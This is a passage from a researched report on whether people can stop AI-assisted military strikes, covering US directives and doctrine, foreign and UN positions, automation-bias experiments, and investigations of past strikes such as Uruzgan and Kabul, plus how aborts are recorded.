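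### Companies and the off switch

NSPM-11 bars companies that supply military AI from disabling, degrading or modifying a system that troops depend on without the government's prior approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The article ties the rule to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which it had blacklisted as a supply chain risk. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policy. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that officials can waive this requirement for up to a year at a time.

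The rule does not reduce the operator's power to abort a strike, because a software supplier takes no part in the attack and could not call it off in any case.

The military has sound reasons for barring suppliers from being able to switch off targeting software. A supplier that did so during a battle could leave troops unable to defend themselves, and an enemy who broke into the supplier's systems could switch it off too. The rule also prevents a company from deciding, after the sale, which wars its product may be used in.

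But the ban on modifying systems also covers repairs. If the supplier discovers that its software mistakes farm trucks for rocket carriers, it needs an official's approval before it can send out a correction or disable the faulty function. This is reasonable for an ordinary update, but if an error is producing false targets every hour, people could die during the delay. The risk would depend heavily on whether someone in the government has the authority to approve an emergency shutdown at night or over a weekend.

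### AI that starts the attack

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on choosing targets. The document is not classified, but the department has not published it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV carries Bloomberg's report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

A new chapter on the future contrasts present systems, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". The change would move the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop", so an attack on the truck would go ahead unless the operator objected in time.

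The reported passages don't specify what the monitor can do, so someone who can only watch would count as a monitor. Monitoring can protect people only if the monitor has the authority to stop the attack, a working control and enough time to use it. The directive guarantees the power to end a single attack only for operator-supervised weapons.

The doctrine is cautious in places. It recognises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, mentions a warning against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. The new edition also has more on reducing civilian harm.

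A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may well describe current practice, but it is only a press statement, and the directive contains no such rule. The chapter concerns the future, so the official and the doctrine can both be right. However, a promise about today's systems gives little assurance about the replacements anticipated in the doctrine.

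### What Congress could require

The Pentagon sets the deactivation rule by directive, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense signed both versions. The department could drop the rule from the next version, as it dropped the lost-communications rule from the second. Congress could prevent that by writing the rule into a statute, which only Congress could repeal.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for the 2027 financial year deals more with organisation. Section 917 would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget, career fields and authority to run operational tests. The House had no matching provision, and Congress had not settled the final bill as of October 2026, according to the National Law Review.

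Who runs the tests could affect how well stop controls work. Under the directive, an official outside the armed services oversees the standards for realistic tests. A command that runs its own tests would know best how its weapons are used and might discover sooner that a shutdown fails under jamming, but it would also be judging weapons it badly wants. Requiring the command to test aborts with a degraded link and report the results to someone outside it would keep the benefit of its experience and limit the conflict of interest.

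### Britain, NATO, China and Russia

Since 2022, the British Ministry of Defence has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts that this may mean real-time supervision or limits set in advance, so British policy, like American policy, permits weapons that nobody can recall. In JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, the ministry tells staff how to apply its AI principles.

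Britain may be reconsidering its policy. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item from 72news.ru about the American doctrine, cites in one line a Financial Times report that Britain might let AI choose targets in war. One second-hand line is weak evidence of a policy change, and it doesn't indicate whether a person could override the AI's choice.

NATO's 2021 principles for military AI include "governability", which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The wording is almost the same as the American one and has the same limitation in the courtyard case, where the weapon is working properly but the scene has changed.

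The power to terminate is central to China's position on autonomous weapons. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks divides them into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout, cannot be terminated once started, kills indiscriminately and can evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon always remains under human control, and people can suspend it at any time.

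"At any time" is a stricter requirement than anything in the American directive, and few fire-and-forget weapons would meet it. The definition of unacceptable weapons is much less demanding if, as the paper seems to intend, a weapon must have all five features. A munition that hunts trucks on its own for hours would fall outside the definition if it had an off switch or could distinguish trucks from houses. Many weapons would also fall between the two categories. For example, a drone that obeys a stop command until somebody jams it can be terminated, but not at any time. China's support for new law is also limited. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed it among 40 states in favour, but "on use only", which would leave countries free to develop and stockpile the weapons.

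Russia, which opposes a new treaty, told the UN talks in 2021 that the control system of an autonomous weapon should allow a human operator or a higher-level control system to change how the weapon works and to deactivate it partly or completely. That higher-level system could be another machine. Russia also says each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

### The UN talks

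States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

In December 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to prevent an agreement to negotiate binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, but few states supported it. The conference ended with a plan to consider "possible measures" over ten days of meetings in 2022.

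The next review conference, in November 2026, went a little further by telling a group of government experts to develop an international instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters.

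The talks ended after four in the morning, following hours of argument over a few words. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the result a "watered-down mandate", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The instruction to produce a draft is progress compared with the ten days of 2021, but it doesn't commit any state to accept that draft.

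The experts' draft of June 2026 also leaves the rule on stopping open. Because it does not require constant direct control, it could permit weapons whose operators set limits in advance and then lose contact. The ICRC wants stricter rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest, with a supervisor able to intervene and switch them off in time. A ban on targeting people would not by itself save the two people in the courtyard, because the weapon's target is the truck. They would depend on the restrictions on weapons aimed at objects, so the details of supervision and deactivation matter more to them than the prohibition, which gets most of the attention.

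States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. No single country could then block it. But a treaty binds only the states that join, and the United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties.

### Which rules bind whom

| Text | Rule on stopping | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | States that have joined the Protocol |
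| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Operators can deactivate functions; the weapon ends an attack or asks if it can't keep to its limits | The US Department of Defense |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Companies may not disable military AI without approval | US agencies, and companies mainly through their contracts |
| US targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Expects people to monitor actions that AI initiates | Nobody strictly; it guides US commanders |
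| JSP 936 (2024) | Applies the British principles on human involvement | The British Ministry of Defence |
| NATO principles (2021) | Ability to deactivate systems that misbehave | Nobody legally; members made a political commitment |
| China's paper (2022) | People can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time | Nobody |
| UN mandate (November 2026) | None yet | Nobody; it commits states to more talks |

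The American directive is the most detailed of these texts on what a weapon must do, and soldiers and officials who ignore it can face discipline within the department. It gives no rights to other states or to people injured by a strike. Article 57 and its customary counterpart bind states towards one another, but they regulate the attack, and neither mentions a control for stopping the weapon. No treaty entitles a government to know whether another country's drones can be stopped.

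## Do people use the power to stop a strike?

In simulations, people often abandon a correct identification of a target because a machine disagrees. Soldiers seem to do this less than civilians, and in a large Israeli experiment they trusted targeting software less than they trusted human analysts. Investigations of real strikes also suggest that somebody may notice a civilian in time, but the person who can stop the strike may not hear about it or believe it.

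### Waiting for approval or acting by default

Engineers call it *management by consent* when a machine proposes an action and waits for the operator to approve it, and *management by exception* when the machine acts unless the operator objects in time. People debating autonomous weapons call the first a human in the loop and the second a human on the loop. Researchers have compared the two in drone simulators for more than twenty years.

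The results conflict. In a target-finding simulation from 2002, operators controlling several drones performed better under consent than under exception. In a later experiment, each operator managed four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a list of targets within a set time. Exception gave the best results on several measures, but operators using it also showed signs of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another experiment tested pilots, air traffic controllers and people with neither background, and found no significant difference between the two arrangements in performance, workload or awareness of the situation.

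Part of the conflict may come from how the tasks were scored. Drones that don't wait for permission will usually hit more targets before time runs out, so scoring by targets destroyed on time favours management by exception. A test of the power to stop a strike would have to count the wrongful attacks that operators prevented and the lawful ones they stopped by mistake.

Operators may also find it easier to let an attack happen than to order one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites research finding that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. When an attack proceeds unless the operator stops it, an operator with doubts can let it go ahead without having approved it.

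### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments presented to participants as drone warfare. In each of 12 trials, the participant saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The participants didn't know that the robot's opinion was random and that it disagreed half the time, whether or not they were right.

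The first experiment had 135 participants and the second, held online, had 423. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer. In the first experiment, initial answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65 per cent to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

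The robots had admitted to participants that they could be wrong. A human appearance did not explain the result either, because people still changed their minds in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box. Uncertainty mattered more. In the first experiment, people who kept their initial judgement had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, while those who changed it had rated theirs at 49. An operator looking at two blurred figures who may be children is unsure in the same way as the people who changed their minds.

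Bad advice led some people to fire at targets they had taken for civilians and others to spare targets they had taken for enemies, although people were more reluctant to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. An unreliable program can therefore also cause mistaken aborts, which in the truck example could let the rockets reach a town.

Trained crews would probably reverse their decisions less often than the participants did. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to be hard and point out that it bears no resemblance to real military identification. The participants also never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. A crew that used the same software for months might discover that its advice was unreliable, although crews don't always learn whether they identified a target correctly.

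### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Then an adviser gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In some rounds there was no adviser.

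People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure can't be compared directly with the much higher reversal rates in the robot experiments, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant.

The more original finding is that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. They did so 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence: beginners think they understand the technology but don't yet know its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course might make a drone crew more likely to defer to its software. However, these figures don't show how often people were wrong to change their answers.

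In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. Across all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

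The study also reports, less convincingly, that both groups rejected correct AI advice (cadets in 44.4 per cent of trials, the public in 45.1) far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials. The design would produce about 524 easier trials with AI advice, so the figure probably includes nearly all of them. If so, many of the supposed rejections were trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

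The evidence for a gap between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is stronger, but the cause of the gap is unclear. Cadets knew more about AI, but they were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right while the public got 52 per cent, close to guessing. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores. It could still reflect who gets into West Point rather than what West Point teaches, and the two surveys were three years apart.

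### Soldiers who distrust the software

Two experiments with far more military participants found the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found strong *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice.

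Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that study participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians. It disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detail about the information behind the recommendation.

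This study is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. But it compares trust in software with trust in people, and a soldier who trusts software less than a colleague can still trust both too much. Participants also decided whether to approve a strike, and refusing at that stage is easier than reversing a commander's approval. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

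Advisers can sway cadets on moral questions too. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser in a realistic command simulation. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an invented war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 48 per cent changed their answer. The share was almost the same for the robot and the human. When the adviser then recommended the reverse, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

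That is a large shift for a life-and-death question, but the study had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they thought about it longer. The dilemma also involved millions of deaths and had no correct answer. The study shows that advice from a familiar partner influences people whether or not the partner is human, but not that a sensor operator would ignore a child on the screen.

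Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. *Trust but Verify*, a Modern War Institute article on his research, reports that they can be sceptical of working alongside AI-enhanced weapons. But the survey measured attitudes, and an officer who distrusts AI in a questionnaire may still accept its proposals when busy.

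### What simulations can show about trained crews

Experiments with civilians can show that advice changes decisions, because researchers assign the advice at random and compare the results. They can also identify conditions, such as uncertainty, that make people more likely to defer to the advice. But they can't establish how often a trained crew would defer. A crew works as a team, knows its equipment, follows ROE and may have a lawyer nearby. It also works long shifts, under a commander who wants the target destroyed. These differences could make crews either more careful or less careful than the participants.

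Experience makes people less likely to follow a machine's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't remove the problem, at least in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

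According to the same review, language models plausibly make automation bias worse, because fluent, assured prose can make an answer seem more certain than it should. None of the studies identified in the review tested this directly. The concern applies to targeting software that writes persuasive explanations of why a truck is hostile.

None of the experiments with advisers tested whether people would abort an approved strike. Participants received a prompt, then kept or changed an answer. After a missile leaves the drone, the operator may have to act without a prompt, because the software has detected nothing and no one else has spoken up. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure failures to act in that situation. Evidence on such failures has to come from real strikes.

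### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 Hornet on 2 April. The Tornado's two crew members and the Hornet's pilot died. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the radio system that identifies friendly aircraft, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

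In the Tornado case, the software classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the Patriot crew believed it was heading towards them. They also lacked a wider picture of who was in the air because the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived.

A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, concluded that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A stop was therefore possible. ARI says the whole event took ten seconds, much less than the board's estimate, so the case gives weaker support to ARI's claim that human control was meaningless at that speed.

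The board also criticised the army's training, which the crew had followed. It taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them more practice against generic threats than in recognising false alarms. In the Hornet case, the officer who readied the launchers did not know there was anything to stop until it was too late.

Distrusting the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports the slightly narrower claim that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members, whose spoken reports the captain relied on, said it was descending towards the ship.

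### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The passengers were civilians, and as many as 23 of them died. No targeting software proposed the attack. The failure was in how people passed on what they saw. The attack is the best-documented case for studying who in a drone crew can speak up.

A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Its crew, in Nevada, described the video to a special forces team on the ground, whose commander had to decide whether the convoy was about to attack. Video analysts in Florida were watching the same video and reported possible children by typed message, but the crew doubted these reports. By the time the information reached the team on the ground, the children were being described as adolescents, and the people discussing the strike considered adolescents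 old enough to fight.

Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike for the US Army, found that the Predator crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed two command posts for failing to give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were no threat. The convoy was roughly 12 kilometres from the commander's troops when the helicopters fired.

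There was ample time to stop the strike. The analysts had seen the most important fact but could report it only by typed message, and the crew, who had the radio, did not believe the report. The ground commander could have called off the attack with one word, but received an account that left out most of the doubt. Anyone was allowed to call an abort, but this did not help because nobody who was worried enough to do so had a direct way to do it.

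The helicopter crews did stop the attack, but only after the first missiles had hit people. They saw brightly coloured clothing, feared that women were present and ceased fire. They could act on what they saw, without needing an analyst to interpret a picture or permission from above.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota in Kabul. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and the strike team expected another attack.

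The team had watched the car for about eight hours. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force inspector general, found that its members had interpreted what they saw to fit their belief that the car carried a bomb. He called this confirmation bias. They took ordinary errands as preparation for an attack, although each was also consistent with a man going about his work.

Said also found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the strike, though he considered the child easy to miss for someone watching live. Two minutes would have been ample time to abort before release if anybody had recognised the child. CNN reported in September 2021 that the CIA had warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children, but only seconds before the missile hit, when it was probably too late to abort.

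The two failures need different solutions. The crew needs a faster connection to the analyst to act on a warning that arrives in the last seconds, but when nobody notices a child for two minutes, the team needs someone whose job is to look for reasons not to fire. Said recommended including such a person in the strike team to challenge its conclusions. The idea is sensible, but a recommendation made after one disaster is not evidence that it works.

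### Strikes that people did stop

The British Harrier pilot who steered a bomb into a field had seen the civilians himself and controlled the weapon. In June 2019, President Trump stopped an attack from the top of the chain of command. He had approved strikes on three Iranian sites after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. By his own account, he asked how many people would die, was told an estimated 150, and called off the strikes ten minutes before they were due. He had the authority to stop them, enough time to do so, and an estimate of the deaths to consider.

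Successful aborts are harder to study than failures to abort because no one is killed and there is seldom a public inquiry. Armed forces may stop strikes every week without anyone outside hearing of it. Published cases therefore can't show how often people stop a strike that should be stopped.

The 2026 strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab often comes up in arguments about targeting software. Kahn and colleagues report that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, its main AI targeting program, extensively in the war with Iran. But this doesn't show that software proposed the school as a target, or that anybody missed a chance to stop the attack.

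### Twenty proposals in five minutes

Suppose the targeting software proposes 20 trucks as targets in five minutes, which gives the operator 15 seconds for each. If the operator doubts two of them and spends a minute discussing each with the commander, only 10 seconds remain for each of the other 18. Questioning one strike leaves less time to check the others, so a conscientious operator is penalised for using the power to stop.

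Suppose a proper check takes 40 seconds, so the operator can complete seven in the five minutes. The fate of the other 13 proposals depends on whether the machine waits for the operator. The table assumes that one proposal in ten is wrong and that a proper check catches every error.

| | Machine waits for a yes | Machine acts unless told no |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals checked properly | 7 | 7 |
| Proposals not checked | 13 wait | 13 go ahead |
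| Wrong targets attacked, on average | 0 | 1.3 |
| Lawful targets left waiting, on average | 11.7 | 0 |

The last row shows why waiting is hard to sustain. A commander who sees nearly 12 good targets waiting will press the operator to work faster, and an operator who gives each truck 15 seconds is approving most of them on trust. Consent then protects people little better than exception does, even though a person has formally approved every strike.

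Reports from Gaza describe something similar. *AI at War*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, summarises an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked around 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the investigation, people often approved its suggestions in under 20 seconds despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent. Kahn and colleagues think the 20-second claim is probably wrong and attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. On their account, commanders had decided how much error was tolerable before any operator looked at a name. The two accounts lead to different remedies, since giving operators more time for each decision would not correct a threshold that was too low.

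Even accurate software can weaken restraint by finding more targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that identifies a hundred lawful targets a year with a system that generates fifty a day, or about 18,000 a year. The law doesn't require armed forces to attack lawful targets, and they have always left many alone, partly because they lacked the staff to find them. He presents this as a theoretical argument and accepts that a state determined to destroy as much as possible might do so without AI.

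A system's accuracy can also make operators less likely to catch its mistakes. Earlier research reviewed by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the system identify 19 trucks correctly has little reason to expect it to be wrong about the twentieth.

Tiredness makes matters worse. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searched for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. As they tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. An operator at the end of a night shift might therefore be more confident when mistaking a truck for a target.

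### Which remedies work

Training is the remedy armed forces mention most. The West Point comparison is encouraging, since cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but the training was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain the gap. The content of training also matters. The Patriot crews were fully trained, but their training had taught them to trust the system. A better course would include software that fails without warning, so that crews practise noticing its errors as well as identifying targets.

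The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the software advising them had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. The comparable civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases. So a label such as "not yet tested on farm vehicles" could help a trained operator decide how far to trust a proposal, provided the label is true.

The evidence on explanations is more mixed. In the Israeli experiment, extra detail removed the gap between approvals of human and AI recommendations because participants became more willing to rely on the software. The abstract describes this as more thoughtful evaluation, but it is an improvement only if the software is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about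 AI. A display designed for stopping strikes would have to show reasons to doubt the target, such as the truck having spent the night at a farm, as well as the evidence for it.

In a drone-scheduling experiment, operators whose displays gave no visual sign of uncertainty tended to treat all probabilities alike. To them, a truck scored at 0.71 would look much the same as one scored at 0.92. This is a good reason to show the difference clearly, but the experiment didn't measure how many bad strikes a better display would prevent.

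Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, though its participants were planning healthy meals. Holbrook's group suggests requiring a period of deliberation before the AI gives its recommendation, or showing the recommendation only on request. For the truck, the operator would record what is in the courtyard before seeing the software's label. This takes time, so it suits a strike on a parked truck much better than defence against an incoming missile.

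The case for giving each operator fewer weapons is the most straightforward. In the drone-scheduling work, operators with a low workload coped fairly well at any level of automation, but those who reached the limit of their attention adopted very different strategies, with varying success. The aircraft experiment gives a rough measure of the effect of pressure. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, which had less time and more obscured pictures. The experiment's design doesn't separate the effect of time from that of visibility.

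A second operator would double the time for each truck from 15 seconds to 30. Halving the number of proposals would do the same without extra staff. Neither would allow the 40 seconds assumed necessary for a proper check. To allow that much time, the commander would have to limit the software to seven proposals in five minutes and accept that some rocket trucks will drive away unexamined.

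## How is an abort recorded and enforced?

A drone strike leaves video, recorded speech, typed messages and computer logs. If it kills civilians, American rules require someone to examine these records. An abort leaves much of the same material, but usually nobody has to examine it, and no armed force appears to publish a regular count of the strikes its people abort. Records also matter for enforcement, because a commander who wants to punish a crew for ignoring an abort call has to show that someone made the call and that the crew heard it.

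### What a strike leaves behind

In the truck example, the drone's video, which normally carries the time and the aircraft's position, would show when the two people entered the courtyard. Recordings of the radio and the crew's intercom would show who spoke up, and saved chat messages would show what analysts elsewhere had reported. The headquarters that approved the strike would have a log naming the commander and any limits on the approval. The drone's control system may record the missile's release and the laser's movements, and the targeting software may record its proposal and score.

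Several units may hold these records, and some data may be in a proprietary format. The Lieber Institute describes a flight test in February 2026 in which an uncrewed American fighter switched in flight between Hivemind and Lattice, a program from another company, Anduril. If someone aborted an attack around the time of such a switch, investigators would need both programs' logs. The article describes Hivemind's logs as auditable but warns that transparency may be limited during legal reviews.

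Most strike records are secret. Commanders, their lawyers and official investigators can normally see them, and members of Congress can ask for them. The public usually sees them only after a disaster. The Los Angeles Times used freedom of information law to obtain transcripts of the Uruzgan drone crew's conversation, and published its account in 2011. The Pentagon released video of the Kabul strike in January 2022, only after The New York Times sued for it.

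Somebody also has to save the evidence before it is lost. After an American air strike near Baghuz, Syria, killed dozens of people in March 2019, an Air Force lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, ordered units to preserve their video and reported a possible war crime, according to a 2021 New York Times investigation. He later went to the Pentagon's inspector general and the Senate because he believed nobody was acting on his report. An Army general who reviewed the case in 2022 found no violation of the law of war but criticised how the military had handled the reporting.

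### Who has to report what

The Pentagon's law of war directive, DoDD 2311.01, requires everyone in the department to report possible violations through the chain of command. They can also report them to a military lawyer or an inspector general. A commander who receives credible information must forward it up the chain without first deciding whether anyone broke the law.

A separate instruction, DoDI 3000.17, covers harm to civilians, including harm from lawful strikes. Commands must assess reports of such harm from sources such as pilots, journalists and relatives of the dead, and decide whether American forces more likely than not caused it. The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress every year. It acknowledged 153 deaths for 2025, a figure that excludes people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed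 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

A commander can order an administrative investigation to find out what went wrong. In the Army, these investigations follow a regulation called AR 15-6. The investigating officer collects records, interviews witnesses and makes findings based on the greater weight of the evidence. The commander can accept or reject the findings, use them to reprimand someone, or send the case to criminal investigators. McHale conducted this kind of investigation into the Uruzgan strike. The surviving records of the crew's speech and the analysts' messages made it possible to trace how "children" had become "adolescents" by the time the information reached the ground commander.

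### The civilian harm programme in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon began a programme in 2022 to prevent, track and investigate civilian harm. Before a strike, for example, its specialists studied who went in and out of a building and whether a smaller bomb would be enough. More than 150 people once did this work, but only about two dozen remained by August 2026, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026).

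In early 2025, Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut 65 per cent of the civilian protection programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington or close the programme. Nine commanders chose the first option, the smallest cut, and two asked to keep everything, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Hegseth then cut more than any of them had recommended. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists and had warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

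In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had stopped meetings, lost or reassigned staff and halted some funding for the civilian harm reduction programme without a formal decision to end it. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) quotes the inspector general's finding that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation, not an attempt to scrap the work. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the department's request in May 2025 that Congress repeal the law requiring its civilian protection centre.

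Record-keeping suffered too. The inspector general found that the department had stopped funding an online platform for tracking civilian harm, according to Al Jazeera, which relayed a report by The Intercept. Southern Command, responsible for Latin America, no longer had a way to receive reports of civilian casualties. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Even if an assistant sorts reports faster, it cannot examine those that nobody received.

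The Pentagon may restore some of the staff under a proposal that would bring the number to about 70, but Hegseth had not signed it by the end of August. Bowman's sources told him that scores of incidents from the war with Iran, many of them Israeli strikes, deserved at least an initial review. With so many deaths to examine, a small staff has little time to study strikes that killed nobody. Yet they could learn a lot from successful aborts, for instance that warnings from analysts keep arriving with only two or three seconds to spare.

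### Why an abort is harder to document

Harm or a suspected crime triggers most of these duties. If the operator in the truck example aborts before release, the commander has no casualties to report to Congress and no building needs a damage assessment. An order to attack people the commander knew were children might be reportable even if the crew refused it, but an ordinary abort gives nobody a reason to suspect a violation.

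An abort before release is probably safer and more common than one after release, but it leaves less evidence. After release, the unit has used up a missile and there is a crater in a field.

Published figures on air operations don't show how many strikes were aborted. The US Air Force has for years released the total number of flights in the Middle East and the number on which an aircraft used a weapon. The difference is not the number of aborts, because most crews who return with their weapons never had an approved target.

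Even an accurate count of aborts would be hard to interpret. Suppose crews stop 3 per cent of approved strikes on average. A unit with 40 approvals then has about a 30 per cent chance of recording no aborts, so a zero would mean little. After 400 approvals, chance alone would almost never produce a zero. It might mean that the unit's crews don't speak up, or that its commanders check targets so well before approval that crews rarely find a problem. Telling the two apart would require the reasons given for aborts and a review of some strikes that went ahead.

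### What Congress might require

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require weapons that use AI to select or recommend targets to record "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". The records would have to be detailed enough for a review after an engagement. An abort is an operator action, so the weapon should record it, but the Pentagon could argue that a strike stopped before release was never an engagement.

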